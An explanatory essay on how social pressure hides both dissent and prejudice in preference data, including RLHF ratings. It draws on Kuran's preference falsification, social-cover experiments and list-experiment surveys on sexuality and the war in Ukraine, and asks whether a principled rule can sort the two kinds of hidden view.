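# Telling suppressed dissent apart from suppressed prejudice when eliciting preferences

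## Hidden views in preference data and the problem of sorting them

Preference elicitation is any method of finding out what people want or value, such as an election or an opinion poll. AI developers also use it when they pay people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give more answers of the kind those people chose. All of these methods depend on people reporting their views honestly, but people often hide views when they fear disapproval. Someone might hide their opposition to a war, for example, or their dislike of immigrants. Many people would want a system that learns from human preferences to take account of the opposition to the war and disregard the dislike of immigrants, but it is hard to state a rule that does this without simply assuming which of the two should count.

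### How ratings shape a model

Most developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, use a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained a language model to imitate them. For some 33,000 prompts, the contractors also ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. The researchers used these rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a given prompt. They then adjusted the language model so that its answers received higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version.

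*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) still presents this sequence as the standard one, and explains that developers rely on comparisons because people find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the reward model also saves money, because developers no longer need a person to judge every answer.

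The reward has a definite meaning. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for two answers to the same prompt, the estimated chance that a labeller prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal rewards have an even chance of being chosen, and a gap of 1 gives the option with the higher reward a chance of about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards so that these chances fit the labellers' choices as closely as possible.

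Hidden views can reverse the preference that a language model learns. Suppose that 60 of a hundred labellers privately prefer answer B to answer A, but 30 of them choose A because they expect their employer to disapprove of B. The data then contain 70 choices for A and 30 for B. The best-fitting gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85 in favour of A, whereas honest choices would have given a gap of about 0.41 in favour of B. Training then pushes the model towards A, and nobody can detect the reversal from the choices alone. The arithmetic is the same whether B contains criticism of a government or contempt for a minority.

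Minority opinions can also disappear when labellers are honest. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that developers train reward models to predict the majority's choice and filter out or play down the items on which labellers disagree most. The result is a single number that doesn't show the disagreement.

Human preferences reach a model in other ways besides ratings. In a September 2026 system card, the document it publishes alongside a new model, Anthropic reports that paid workers help improve its models by choosing the answers they prefer. It also reports training the models towards a constitution, a written account of the values they should follow. Anthropic and OpenAI have each also consulted members of the public about the rules for their models.

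### Private views and avowed views

A person's private view is what they think or want when no one else will learn of it, and their avowed view is what they are willing to say under their own name to people who may judge them. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989), an economist's paper on why revolutions surprise people, uses the term preference falsification for misstating one's wants because of social pressure. In Kuran's model, a person weighs the reputation a stated view will earn them against the discomfort of misrepresenting themselves. The definition applies whether the hidden view is admirable or ugly.

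Kuran's 1989 paper equates a person's private preference with the position they would take in a secret ballot. His later book, quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*, defines it as what someone "would express in the absence of social pressures". These definitions usually agree, but they can differ for someone whose neighbours have always treated their desires as disgraceful. That person may still feel ashamed when voting in private, and vote accordingly. The vote is their private preference by the secret-ballot definition, but one could argue that it was still cast under social pressure and so doesn't meet the book's definition.

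A labeller's ratings fall somewhere between a private view and an avowed one, because labellers answer to an employer but not to their neighbours. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the people who produce these ratings are paid annotators inside managed production systems. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive. Sensitive texts included political, toxic and sexual material, and the rough cutoff was 75 per cent agreement. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled hard cases in a shared chat room. Labellers working under these conditions have good reason to pick the answer the company would pick.

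It is uncertain how much this changed the InstructGPT ratings. A separate group of labellers, hired without screening, preferred the trained model's answers at about the same rate as the screened group did. That result offers some reassurance about ordinary prompts but is weaker evidence about contested ones, because only 6.9 per cent of the prompts used to train the reward model contained sensitive content and only 1.1 per cent asked for a moral judgment.

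A rating can also be unstable or surprising without the rater concealing anything. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue, culture, instructions and interface design among the things that affect people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which the same person had given markedly different scores to an identical exchange with a chatbot, and attributed 25 of them to the person having no real preference. One rater scored a routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A developer who finds that people answer differently in private therefore has to rule out noise before asking what sort of view they were hiding.

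### Dissent, prejudice and six cases

Six people give an idea of the range of views that social pressure can hide.

- A gay man in a hostile town tells no one about his orientation. He has absorbed enough of the town's opinion to be half ashamed of it.
- A citizen opposes a war that their country is fighting, in a state that punishes people for saying so.
- An employee privately disapproves of having an openly gay manager. Colleagues would think badly of this, so the employee keeps it quiet.
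- A Democrat, whose friends all want to cut police budgets, quietly opposes the cuts.
- A researcher believes an empirical claim that is unpopular among colleagues, and avoids mentioning it.
- A person feels hostility to a minority and wishes they did not.

Suppressed dissent is a hidden view that opposes a prevailing opinion and that others would have reason to hear. Suppressed prejudice is hidden hostility to people, or a low opinion of them, because of the group they belong to. The citizen's opposition to the war fits the definition of dissent easily, and the person's hostility to a minority fits the definition of prejudice. The employee's disapproval of a manager for being gay is harder to place. It looks like a low opinion of someone because of their group, but the employee may describe it as a religious conviction about sexual conduct that now runs against the prevailing opinion at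 work, and some people would insist that others have reason to hear it.

Hidden views are hard to sort because both definitions contain a value judgment. To call a hidden view dissent, one must decide that others have reason to hear it, and people who think the view is worthless will disagree. The definition of prejudice contains a less obvious judgment about which groups it protects, since few people object to a low opinion of the members of a violent gang. Anyone applying it must also decide whether a claim about a group expresses a low opinion of its members or only states a fact. If the researcher's unpopular claim is about an average difference between two ethnic groups, colleagues who think it is true will probably classify it differently from colleagues who think it is baseless, and more information about the researcher's silence will not settle their disagreement.

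Survey researchers make the same judgment when they name their studies. A *‘preference falsification’ directory* on the website of the writer Gwern includes two papers from 2022 that use list experiments, a survey method that estimates how common a sensitive view is without revealing who holds it. Chapkovski and Schaub used it to study support for Russia's war against Ukraine, and put "secret dissent" in their title. Igarashi and Nagayoshi used it to study attitudes to immigrants in Japan, and put "prejudiced" in theirs. Both word choices are reasonable, but they reflect the researchers' own judgment, because a list experiment only estimates how many people hold a view.

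### Two ways to get it wrong

A sorting criterion is a rule for deciding which hidden views a system should learn from and which it should set aside. It can fail by excluding dissent or by admitting prejudice.

When dissent is lost, decision-makers misjudge what people think. Kuran recounts that in September 1977, sixteen months before the Iranian monarchy fell, the CIA judged in a study that the Shah's position was very secure. Many Iranians' public loyalty concealed how little support he had. An AI system that learns only from what people dare to say would make the same mistake. It would tell a citizen who privately opposes the war that the war is popular, giving them one more reason to keep quiet. The harm grows as more institutions rely on such systems. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that governments, schools and hospitals are handing AI more of the work of informing and advising people,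 and that flaws in how developers collected the ratings carry over into those institutions with the model.

When a system learns people's prejudices, it does most harm to the people those prejudices are directed against. A reward model does not treat malicious preferences differently from others, so if enough labellers prefer answers that demean a minority, those answers earn a higher reward and the language model gives more of them. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace this to the theory behind the method. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, describes how to pursue a set of preferences consistently but does not specify which preferences are acceptable. Adding up many people's preferences does not solve the problem, since the total may not match what is acceptable either. Some people who hold the prejudice would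 also be worse off, because someone who wishes they did not feel hostile to a minority would hardly want a machine to act on that feeling.

The gay man could suffer from both errors. If a system set aside his hidden desires, it would give him the town's advice about how to live. But if it learned from everything he privately feels, it would also learn from his shame, and might treat his low opinion of gay people, including himself, as another preference to satisfy.

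A designer who wants to lose less dissent must usually admit more prejudice, and the balance depends on how much harm each error does. Let p be the probability that a given hidden view is prejudice, L the harm from losing a piece of dissent, and A the harm from admitting a prejudice. Setting the view aside has an expected harm of (1 − p)L and admitting it has an expected harm of pA, so setting it aside does less expected harm when p is greater than L/(L + A). If the two harms are equal, the threshold is one half. If losing dissent is three times as harmful, the threshold rises to three quarters, and the system learns from many more doubtful views. People will understandably disagree about L and A, since someone who lives under a censor will tend to put L high and someone from a group that many people privately despise will tend to put A high.

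### What would make a criterion principled

The objection to having a developer avoid this problem by listing acceptable opinions is that the list would only record what the developer already believed. Ouyang and colleagues discuss a more demanding standard from Gabriel (2020), who argued that designers should look for fair principles that people could endorse on reflection even though their moral beliefs differ widely. Applied to hidden views, that standard suggests three requirements.

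A principled criterion is one that people can apply without first deciding which views are right. The definitions of dissent and prejudice both contain a value judgment, so the criterion has to rely on some other feature of a view, such as its subject matter, the harm that acting on it would cause, or whether the person who holds it also rejects it.

It also treats political sides alike. If the Democrat's hidden opposition to police cuts counts as dissent, so should a Republican's hidden support for gun control, provided the two views are alike in every respect the criterion mentions.

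Two people with the same evidence should be able to work out whether a designer correctly applied a rule for telling suppressed dissent from suppressed prejudice. This counts against any rule that depends on motives nobody can observe.

The screening test for InstructGPT's contractors is a real example of a sorting rule, though it sorted people rather than views. The test is easy to check because agreement with the researchers is measured as a percentage. It fails the requirement to leave open which views are right, because the researchers' labels served as the correct answers. Whether it treated political sides alike depends on the politics of the researchers who wrote those labels.

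A filter for consistency does better on all three counts. Ghafouri and colleagues tested the effect of removing the raters who most often contradict themselves on similar questions. Anyone can calculate a rater's consistency without taking a position on the questions, and the raters' ideology explained almost none of the variation in it. Removing the less consistent raters still flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts, because those raters had tended to see less harm. But the filter does not help distinguish dissent from prejudice, because a person with a settled dislike of a minority can be as consistent as a person with a settled objection to a war.

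## How social pressure hides dissent and prejudice in the same way

Economists and psychologists give nearly identical accounts of how social pressure leads people to hide their views, though economists have mostly treated this silence as a loss of honest opinion and psychologists have mostly treated it as a check on bigotry. The similarity suggests that a designer can't separate dissent from prejudice by asking why people kept quiet.

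### Thresholds and sudden change

Kuran puts the trade-off between reputation and honesty into a formula. The total benefit a person gets from stating a view is

R(y) + N(y | x)

where x is the private view, y is the view the person states, R is the effect on their reputation and N is the satisfaction of honesty, which shrinks as y moves away from x. The person states whichever y makes the total largest. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the book that develops the theory, Kuran also considers the benefit of getting the outcome one wants. That benefit rarely affects what people say, because a single voice has almost no influence on the outcome.

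Kuran assumes that openly taking a position benefits a person's reputation more when more people openly share it, because supporters give one another company and a sense of importance. Someone who privately opposes the government therefore has a threshold, the amount of visible opposition at which speaking out becomes worthwhile. This threshold is low for people who oppose the government strongly, because they find pretending hardest to bear, and higher for those with milder objections or more to lose.

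Suppose that ten people privately hold the same unpopular view, and each will voice it once a certain number of the others have done so. Their thresholds are

0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

The first person speaks at once. Nobody else is willing to speak with only one companion, so the other nine stay silent. Now lower the threshold of one person from 2 to 1:

0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9

Now the first speaker prompts the second, those two prompt the third, and so on until all ten have spoken. The average threshold has fallen only from 4.6 to 4.5, and nobody's private view has changed. An observer who met both groups would see one person speak out in the first and all ten in the second, and would probably conclude that the groups held different views.

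Kuran uses this to explain why revolutions surprise even their leaders. In the spring of 1978, Ayatollah Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would survive the unrest, yet Khomeini replaced him within a year. In early 1917, Lenin predicted that his generation would die before the revolution came, and the Tsar fell within weeks. Kuran later applied the theory to Eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991), arguing that people who hid their dislike of communist governments had misled everyone, including themselves, about the chances of a successful uprising.

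A small change in one person's willingness to speak would have the same effect whether the ten people were citizens who oppose a war or employees who object to having a gay manager. *Justifying Dissent* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a similar effect may have helped the Nazis. If many Germans were antisemitic but reluctant to admit it, Nazi rhetoric would have freed a large number of them to speak. Blaming economic elites carried less stigma, so fewer people kept that view to themselves, and rhetoric against elites would have freed fewer to speak.

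### How a respectable reason lowers the cost of speaking

A person may also break their silence because they have gained social cover, a publicly known reason that lets them voice a stigmatised view without others assuming the worst motive. Bursztyn and colleagues give the example of a Democrat who opposes cutting police budgets and worries that friends will attribute this to racial intolerance. If a credible study finds that the cuts would increase violent crime, the Democrat can cite it for cover, even if it did not change their own opinion.

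In their model, a person decides whether to speak publicly in favour of a policy. The benefit of speaking is

B = β(E[w] + t)

Here w is the good the policy would do for society, and E[w] is the person's estimate of it. The person's own taste for the policy, over and above that estimate, is t, and β measures how much they value speaking their mind. The social cost of speaking is

S = γ(the audience's estimate of t − the average t)

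where γ measures how much the person cares about the audience's opinion. The audience disapproves of a high t, which it takes as a sign of extreme views. People speak if B is greater than S.

Suppose β is 1, γ is 0.5, and tastes are spread evenly from −10 to 10, so their average is 0. At first everyone thinks the policy would do slight harm, so E[w] is −2. A credible study then raises everyone's estimate to 1.

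| | Who speaks | Audience's estimate of a speaker's t | Social cost S | Share of people who speak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No study | t above 6 | 8 | 4 | 20% |
| Study, but the audience doesn't know that speakers saw it | t above 3 | 8 | 4 | 35% |
| Study, and the audience knows that speakers saw it | t above 2 | 6 | 3 | 40% |

The rise from 20 to 35 per cent is ordinary persuasion, since people now think better of the policy. The further rise to 40 per cent comes from social cover. An audience that knows about the study realises that people with milder tastes now have a reason to speak, so it thinks less badly of anyone who does. This leads people with even milder tastes to speak too.

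The study also makes moderates and extremists harder to tell apart. Before it appeared, the audience knew that every speaker had a taste above 6. Afterwards, half of the speakers have tastes between 2 and 6. All speakers can cite the same study, so the audience cannot tell which half a speaker is in. More people say what they privately think, but the audience learns less about a speaker's motive from each statement.

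A study can give a speaker cover as long as the audience believes it might have convinced the speaker, even if the audience isn't convinced. Bursztyn and colleagues prove that a study can provide cover even if it puts off as many people as it persuades. An argument doesn't provide cover when only people with the stigmatised motive are likely to have come across it, because citing it then reveals that motive.

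Even an audience that knew a speaker's t exactly would not know whether the speaker was prejudiced, because the model uses a single number to cover every reason a person might like a policy more than its expected benefits warrant. A shopkeeper frightened of burglars and a racist who wants the police to harass Black people could both have a t of 8.

### The same experiment with liberals and conservatives

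Bursztyn and colleagues tested the theory on liberals in October 2021 and again a year later. Participants logged in with their Twitter accounts and read a *Washington Post* article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that putting more police on the streets reduces violent crime. The researchers then invited them to join a campaign against defunding the police. Those who joined saw the article again and decided whether to let the campaign post a tweet from their account.

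Participants in one group could post a tweet saying that they had seen the article before joining the campaign, which implied that it might have persuaded them. The other group's tweet said that they had seen it after joining, which ruled that out. Both versions were true, because everyone had seen the article twice. Everyone had already joined the campaign, so the article's effect on their private views could not explain a difference between the groups. No tweets were posted, because the researchers had said that the campaign would post only once they had surveyed people in every US county, and they deliberately recruited too few people for that to happen.

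They had run a similar experiment in March 2021 with Republicans and independents who agreed to join a campaign to deport all illegal Mexican immigrants immediately. Participants watched a 30-second clip in place of the article. In it, Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News presenter, argued that illegal immigrants commit violent crimes at much higher rates than citizens. The tweets again differed only in whether the participant received a link to the clip before or after joining.

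To find out how an audience would react, the researchers showed the tweets to other people, all Democrats or independents. Each participant saw one tweet and guessed whether the person who had chosen to post it had donated to a charity. For the police tweets, the charity was the NAACP, a Black civil rights organisation. For the deportation tweets, it was a relief fund for children at the Mexican border. To measure punishment, the researchers also let participants deny the poster a $1 bonus, at no gain to themselves.

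| | Against defunding the police, no cover | With cover | For deportation, no cover | With cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants who agreed to post | 55% | 66% | 47% | 64% |
| Audience members who guessed that the person had donated | 27% | 35% | 8.5% | 13.4% |
| Audience members who denied the bonus | 47% | 40% | 80% | 74% |

Cover made liberals 11 percentage points more likely to post and conservatives 17 points more likely. In both cases the audience also judged the person less harshly. The researchers found no significant difference when they ran the before-and-after comparison on two causes with little stigma, protecting the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time, so it is unlikely that participants simply preferred the word "before".

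Weaker evidence suggests that the quality of the reason matters. When the researchers removed the references to Princeton and to scientific evidence from the police tweet, the effect of cover on people's stated willingness to post fell from 11 points to 5, but the sample was too small to establish that the drop was real.

The effect was larger among conservatives, but the gap is small enough to be due to chance, and the experiments also used different reasons and different kinds of people. It therefore doesn't show that prejudice needs more cover than dissent. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have felt more stigma than Democrats, or may have expected the clip to persuade their followers more than Democrats expected the article to.

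The audience's reactions suggest that it is risky to sort views by the reasons people attach to them. The audience gave people credit for a word that the researchers had assigned to them. The researchers chose at random which tweet each participant could post, so the two groups had the same mix of motives, on average, when they received the offer. The offer of cover may have drawn in some people with milder views, but it could not have made any individual less prejudiced.

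### A change of title

*Disguising Prejudice* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2020) first presented this mechanism as a way for bigots to hide. Its two experiments concerned donations to an anti-immigrant organisation and used a study claiming that immigrants increase crime. People thought a donor less intolerant if they knew the donor had heard of the study before donating. Participants were also substantially more likely to donate publicly when others would know they had seen the study. The paper's explanation was that prejudiced people could blend in with unprejudiced people whom the study had persuaded.

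Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2022) stated in the working-paper version of *Justifying Dissent* that it superseded the 2020 paper. They had added the police experiments but kept the core of the explanation. The 2020 paper is mainly about the prejudiced person who passes as someone who was persuaded, while *Justifying Dissent* gives more attention to the moderate who no longer fears being taken for an extremist. In the example above, the prejudiced person could have a taste of 8 and the moderate a taste of 4, with both citing the same study.

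The new title shows that the mechanism can be described in terms of either dissent or xenophobia. The economists use "dissent" broadly enough to include the victimising of protected groups, so in their usage all suppressed prejudice is also suppressed dissent. The change doesn't mean that they had come to think better of anti-immigrant views. The published paper still introduces the deportation experiments as a study of xenophobia, just after calling the police experiments a study of dissent. Because the two sets of experiments had the same design and their results went in the same direction, the economists could call one dissent and the other xenophobia only by judging the views themselves.

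### The psychologists' version

The psychologists Christian Crandall and Amy Eshleman had described much the same process in 2003 in their justification-suppression model of prejudice. *Perceived authenticity as a vicarious justification for prejudice* (White and Crandall, 2022) summarises the model's four parts. Genuine prejudice is the negative feeling a person has towards a group before they do anything to control it. Suppression is the effort not to express that feeling, either because other people would object or because the person would feel guilty or ashamed. A justification is anything that lets the person feel able to express the prejudice without those consequences, and expression follows.

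Here, other people's objections correspond to the social cost S, and a justification corresponds to social cover. Both theories also imply that people look for excuses only when they expect disapproval. White and Crandall note that nobody needs a justification for saying they hate rapists, which fits the finding that social cover made no difference to tweets about the rainforest.

The justification-suppression model begins with someone who is already prejudiced, so the reasons that person gives can only release an existing feeling. It isn't designed to describe someone who reads a study and changes their mind. In the economists' model, by contrast, cover works because such people exist. If a Democrat posted an article about policing, a psychologist might therefore see an excuse for racial hostility, while an economist might see a moderate who finally felt safe. Deciding between these interpretations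 would require separate evidence of how the Democrat felt about Black people.

White and Crandall offer evidence that prejudiced people use principles selectively. In earlier experiments, they asked people about a man who was fired for what he said. When the man had made anti-Black remarks, more prejudiced participants were more likely to say that the firing violated his freedom of speech, with a correlation of 0.43. When he had criticised the police or his coworkers, the correlation was only 0.09.

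This is good evidence that prejudice influences when people appeal to free speech, but it is a poor guide to any one person's motives. A correlation of 0.43 means prejudice accounts for about 18 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Dissenters may also defend free speech selectively. Someone who secretly opposes a war would probably defend a colleague more warmly if they were fired for criticising the war than if they were fired for supporting it, and few people would call that prejudice.

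### Are there any reliable differences?

Whether people keep quiet out of shame or fear doesn't reliably show whether they are hiding prejudice or dissent. People feel shame when they break a norm they have absorbed, and they can absorb a cruel norm as easily as a decent one. The gay man in the hostile town is ashamed of a desire that involves no prejudice against anyone. The employee who disapproves of a gay manager may feel no shame, and keep quiet only because colleagues would object. The justification-suppression model includes both feelings, whereas the social penalties in the economists' models depend only on what other people think.

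Dissent can't be reliably told apart from prejudice by assuming that dissenters fear the state while prejudiced people fear their friends and colleagues. That assumption fits Kuran's examples of revolutions, but it doesn't fit the Democrat. In a survey by Bursztyn and colleagues, 80 per cent of Democrats expected a significant or strong backlash if they opposed defunding the police on social media. The paper also cites a 2021 poll in which only 25 per cent of Democrats wanted less police spending in their own area. The pressure came mainly from other liberals, and it discouraged people from voicing what was probably a majority opinion. Support for deportation mostly attracts disapproval from political opponents, and cover also made people more willing to express it.

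Knowing who disapproves is even less helpful when people dispute whether a view is prejudiced. Bursztyn and Fasnacht (2026) held votes at the University of California, Berkeley, on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Making the votes public nearly doubled abstention and reduced support for the stigmatised option. These distortions disappeared when voters could instead choose a threshold that determined whether and when their vote became public. The experiment shows that social pressure changed the result, but people who disagree about transgender athletes will disagree about whether that pressure silenced dissent or restrained prejudice.

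There is also little good evidence that dissenters are more willing than prejudiced people to give reasons, because almost everyone likes to have one. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked 402 Democrats to choose between an anti-defunding tweet that mentioned the article and one that didn't, more than 80 per cent chose the one that did, whether or not the article offered cover. Prejudiced people have at least as much incentive to find a respectable argument, and some are skilled at it. Bursztyn and colleagues quote a 1981 interview in which Lee Atwater, a Republican strategist, described how politicians had moved from racial slurs in 1954 to talk of states' rights, and later to talk of tax cuts.

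Failing to give reasons for an opinion is not a reliable sign of prejudice. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that some subjects lack strong evidence on any side, so an audience that demands proof will silence reasonable opinions along with prejudiced ones. People may also withhold good evidence. Someone who believes that some employers discriminate against men might know of a sound experiment that supports this but not mention it, because listeners may assume that anyone who cites such research is sexist.

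## What veiled surveys and AI interviewers can and cannot reveal

A designer can't decide what to do with a hidden view until someone finds out that people hold it. List experiments can show how common the view is, and some researchers now use AI interviewers to learn why people hold their opinions.

### How a list experiment works

In a list experiment, a researcher randomly divides a sample into two groups. People in one group read a few ordinary statements, say four, and report how many are true of them without saying which. People in the other read the same statements plus a sensitive one, and also report only a total. Because the assignment is random, both groups should agree with about the same number of ordinary statements on average, so any difference between their average totals should come from the sensitive statement.

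Suppose the average is 2.10 in the group with the short list and 2.37 in the group with the long list. Each person who agrees with the sensitive statement adds one to their total, so the estimated share who agree is

2.37 − 2.10 = 0.27

or 27 per cent.

This estimate is much less precise than one from a direct question, because people also differ in how many ordinary statements they agree with. With 1,000 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error is

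1.96 × √(1/1,000 + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.088

so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 36 per cent. If 1,000 people answered a direct question honestly, the margin would be less than 3 points. To get a list experiment's margin down to 3 points, a researcher would need about 8,500 people in each group.

The result is a rate for the whole group and does not identify who holds the view. Someone who reports a total of 3 may or may not have counted the sensitive statement. People who agree with every statement or with none do reveal their answer to the sensitive one, so researchers choose ordinary statements that people rarely all accept or all reject.

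This limits how an AI developer could use the method. In the earlier example of a hundred labellers, 60 privately preferred answer B but only 30 chose it. A list experiment could in principle detect the gap, but it could not identify the 30 labellers who misreported their preference. The developer could correct the overall share, but only by running a separate experiment for each pair of answers. With two groups of 1,000 people per experiment, a single comparison for each of InstructGPT's 33,000 or so prompts would require about 66 million responses.

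### A hidden minority and hidden hostility to it

*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Anti-Gay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2013) used a list experiment to ask 2,516 people in the United States about their sexuality and their attitudes to gay people. Participants answered online and anonymously. About half read four ordinary statements, reported how many were true for them, and then answered the sensitive question directly. The others read those four plus the sensitive statement and reported only the total. Comparing the two groups therefore measures how much people hide even in an anonymous survey.

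The estimates in the table come from the published version, *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017), which uses the same 2,516 people and adds later experiments.

| Answer | Asked directly | Veiled list | Change in points (margin of error) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is not heterosexual | 11.3% | 18.6% | +7.3 (±7.0) |
| Has had a same-sex sexual experience | 17.2% | 27.4% | +10.1 (±7.5) |
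| Is attracted to the same sex | 13.9% | 15.3% | +1.3 (±7.1) |
| Would not be happy to have an openly gay manager | 16.2% | 27.0% | +10.8 (±7.4) |
| Does not think hiring discrimination should be illegal | 14.4% | 24.7% | +10.3 (±6.5) |
| Opposes adoption by gay people | 12.9% | 18.8% | +5.9 (±6.7) |
| Opposes same-sex marriage | 18.8% | 23.0% | +4.2 (±6.2) |
| Thinks gay people can choose to change | 22.2% | 15.2% | −7.0 (±6.9) |

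The same survey method detected both people hiding their sexuality and people hiding their unease about gay people. Coffman and colleagues concluded that participants faced two norms at once, one against being openly gay and one against being unaccepting of gay people. A system that learned only from the direct answers would underestimate both groups. The veiled answers would correct both errors, but a designer could not tell from the figures that the system should learn from the 7-point rise and set aside the 11-point one.

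The figures also cannot show whether the same people hold several of the hidden views. The gay man in the hostile town might be counted in the top row for his sexuality and also among those unhappy about a gay manager, because he has absorbed the town's opinion. Each list experiment gives only a separate group rate, so nobody can tell how many participants were like him.

The manager question also does not show why someone answered no. The question was whether people would be "happy" to have an openly lesbian, gay or bisexual manager. A participant might say no out of contempt, because of a religious objection, or because they did not care about a manager's sexuality and "happy" seemed too strong a word. To separate these reasons, researchers would need further questions, such as asking the same person about a manager from a different group.

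People seemed to hide whatever their own circle would disapprove of. Among Christians, the share who said they were not heterosexual rose from 8 to 21 per cent when the survey was veiled, while it hardly changed among people with no religion. Opposition to same-sex marriage rose from 10 to 20 per cent among Democrats. Among Republicans, who could oppose it more openly, it rose from 48 to 54 per cent, which could be chance. But unhappiness about a gay manager nearly doubled among Republicans, from 35 to 67 per cent, so they apparently felt the norm against prejudice at work too. These figures are rough because the sample included only 400 Republicans. The sample was also young and liberal, with a median age of 26, so Coffman and colleagues rely on the differences between the two methods and do not treat the percentages as national estimates.

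### Hidden opposition to a war

Chapkovski and Schaub (2022), in *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war*, applied the method to a view that most people outside Russia would call dissent. In April 2022, less than six weeks after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, they surveyed 3,000 Russians on Toloka, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The ordinary items were monthly payments to poor families, legal same-sex marriage and state measures to prevent abortion. The sensitive item was "the actions of the Russian armed forces in Ukraine".

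When asked directly, 68 per cent of respondents said they supported those actions, but the list experiment estimated support at 53 per cent. The gap was concentrated in the half of the sample who described themselves as unwilling to take risks. Support in that group was 66 per cent under direct questioning and 46 per cent in the list experiment, while the method made little difference in the other half. This pattern is consistent with people hiding their opposition out of fear.

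The respondents were younger, better educated and more urban than Russians in general. When Chapkovski and Schaub weighted the answers to match the population's age, sex and education, support for the war rose to 71 per cent in the direct question and 61 per cent in the list experiment. They later reported that the published version of the study, which used new data, also found a gap of about 10 points. In all of these estimates, a majority still supported the war.

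Similar research in China found a wider gap. According to *Do Chinese citizens conceal opposition to the CCP in surveys*, more than 90 per cent of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments estimated support at only 50 to 70 per cent.

### When people miscount

A gap between a direct question and a list experiment can also appear when nobody is hiding anything. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2023), in *Is Putin's popularity (still) real*, found this with placebo tests, which are list experiments about something people have no reason to conceal. In June 2022, 84 per cent of Russians told interviewers that they supported Vladimir Putin, while a list experiment gave 63 per cent. But support for Fidel Castro, the late Cuban leader, was also lower in a list experiment, at 40 per cent compared with 54 per cent when people were asked directly. With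 a different kind of list, the gap was 31 points for Castro and 29 for Putin.

Russians probably have little to fear from admitting that they dislike Castro, so Frye and colleagues think it more likely that people undercount as a list gets longer, a problem known as artificial deflation. They conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they cannot rule out some concealment.

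This weakens the evidence about the war, because Chapkovski and Schaub's 15-point gap is about the same size as the smaller gap for Castro, and they describe no placebo test of their own. But undercounting does not easily explain why the gap was so much larger among cautious people, unless they are also worse at counting. The placebo tests also used face-to-face interviews, and people filling in an online form may count more carefully. Some Russians probably hid their opposition to the war, but how many did so is very uncertain.

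Undercounting could also have inflated the American results. Participants indicated that they were not heterosexual, or would not be happy to have a gay manager, by leaving a statement out of their total, so someone who counted too few statements by mistake would have looked the same as someone giving one of those answers.

Coffman and colleagues tested in 2015 whether the veil itself changes answers, using eight harmless questions, such as whether people were wearing a wristwatch. Seven showed no significant gap. The eighth asked whether people's birthdays fell on an odd-numbered day, and the share saying yes dropped by 11 points under the veil. Its list used the same ordinary statements as the question about a gay manager, which had produced a gap of the same size. When they reused those statements with a question about contact lenses, the gap was only about 1 point, so the birthday result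 may have been a fluke. The average drop across all eight questions was about 2 points, too small to account for the gaps of 7 to 11 points on sensitive questions.

Coffman and colleagues asked 5,832 people some of the questions in two forms. When the statement was "I consider myself to be heterosexual", the measured share of non-heterosexual people rose from 12 per cent with direct questions to 22 per cent with the veiled method. When the statement was about being non-heterosexual, the share was 14 per cent with either method. The researchers suspect that people find it easier to leave a statement out of their count than to include a stigmatised one, even when nobody can tell which statements they counted.

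Undercounting would produce the same pattern, since it makes a hidden view look more common when people express it by leaving a statement out, and less common when they express it by counting one. Suppose that it affects both wordings equally, and let h be the share of people hiding their sexuality and d the share who undercount. Then

h + d = 10.1
h − d = −0.1

which gives h = 5.0. On that assumption, about 5 per cent of the sample were hiding that they were not heterosexual, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. The original estimate was 7.3. The same calculation for all four questions that the researchers reworded gives an average of only 2.6 points.

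The same doubt applies to an apparent case of hidden tolerance. In another 2015 survey, 18 per cent of people said directly that they would prefer openly gay, lesbian and transgender people to avoid working closely with children, but only 9 per cent did so under the veil. Coffman and colleagues suggest that people wanted to seem protective of children. If so, a designer would be wrong to assume that private views are always harsher than public ones. But people expressed this preference under the veil by including a statement in their count, so undercounting would also have made the preference look rarer.

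### Did the view exist before the question?

List experiments are meant to uncover views that people already hold. Some hidden views clearly fit that description, since the gay man in the hostile town knew about his desires long before any survey. But when norms change, some people start saying what they already thought, while others adopt new opinions, perhaps because those around them suddenly seem to agree. Still others had a vague discomfort that they never thought of as an objection. An employee might dislike the jokes at work for years but regard them as part of the job, and decide they were wrong only once colleagues begin to complain.

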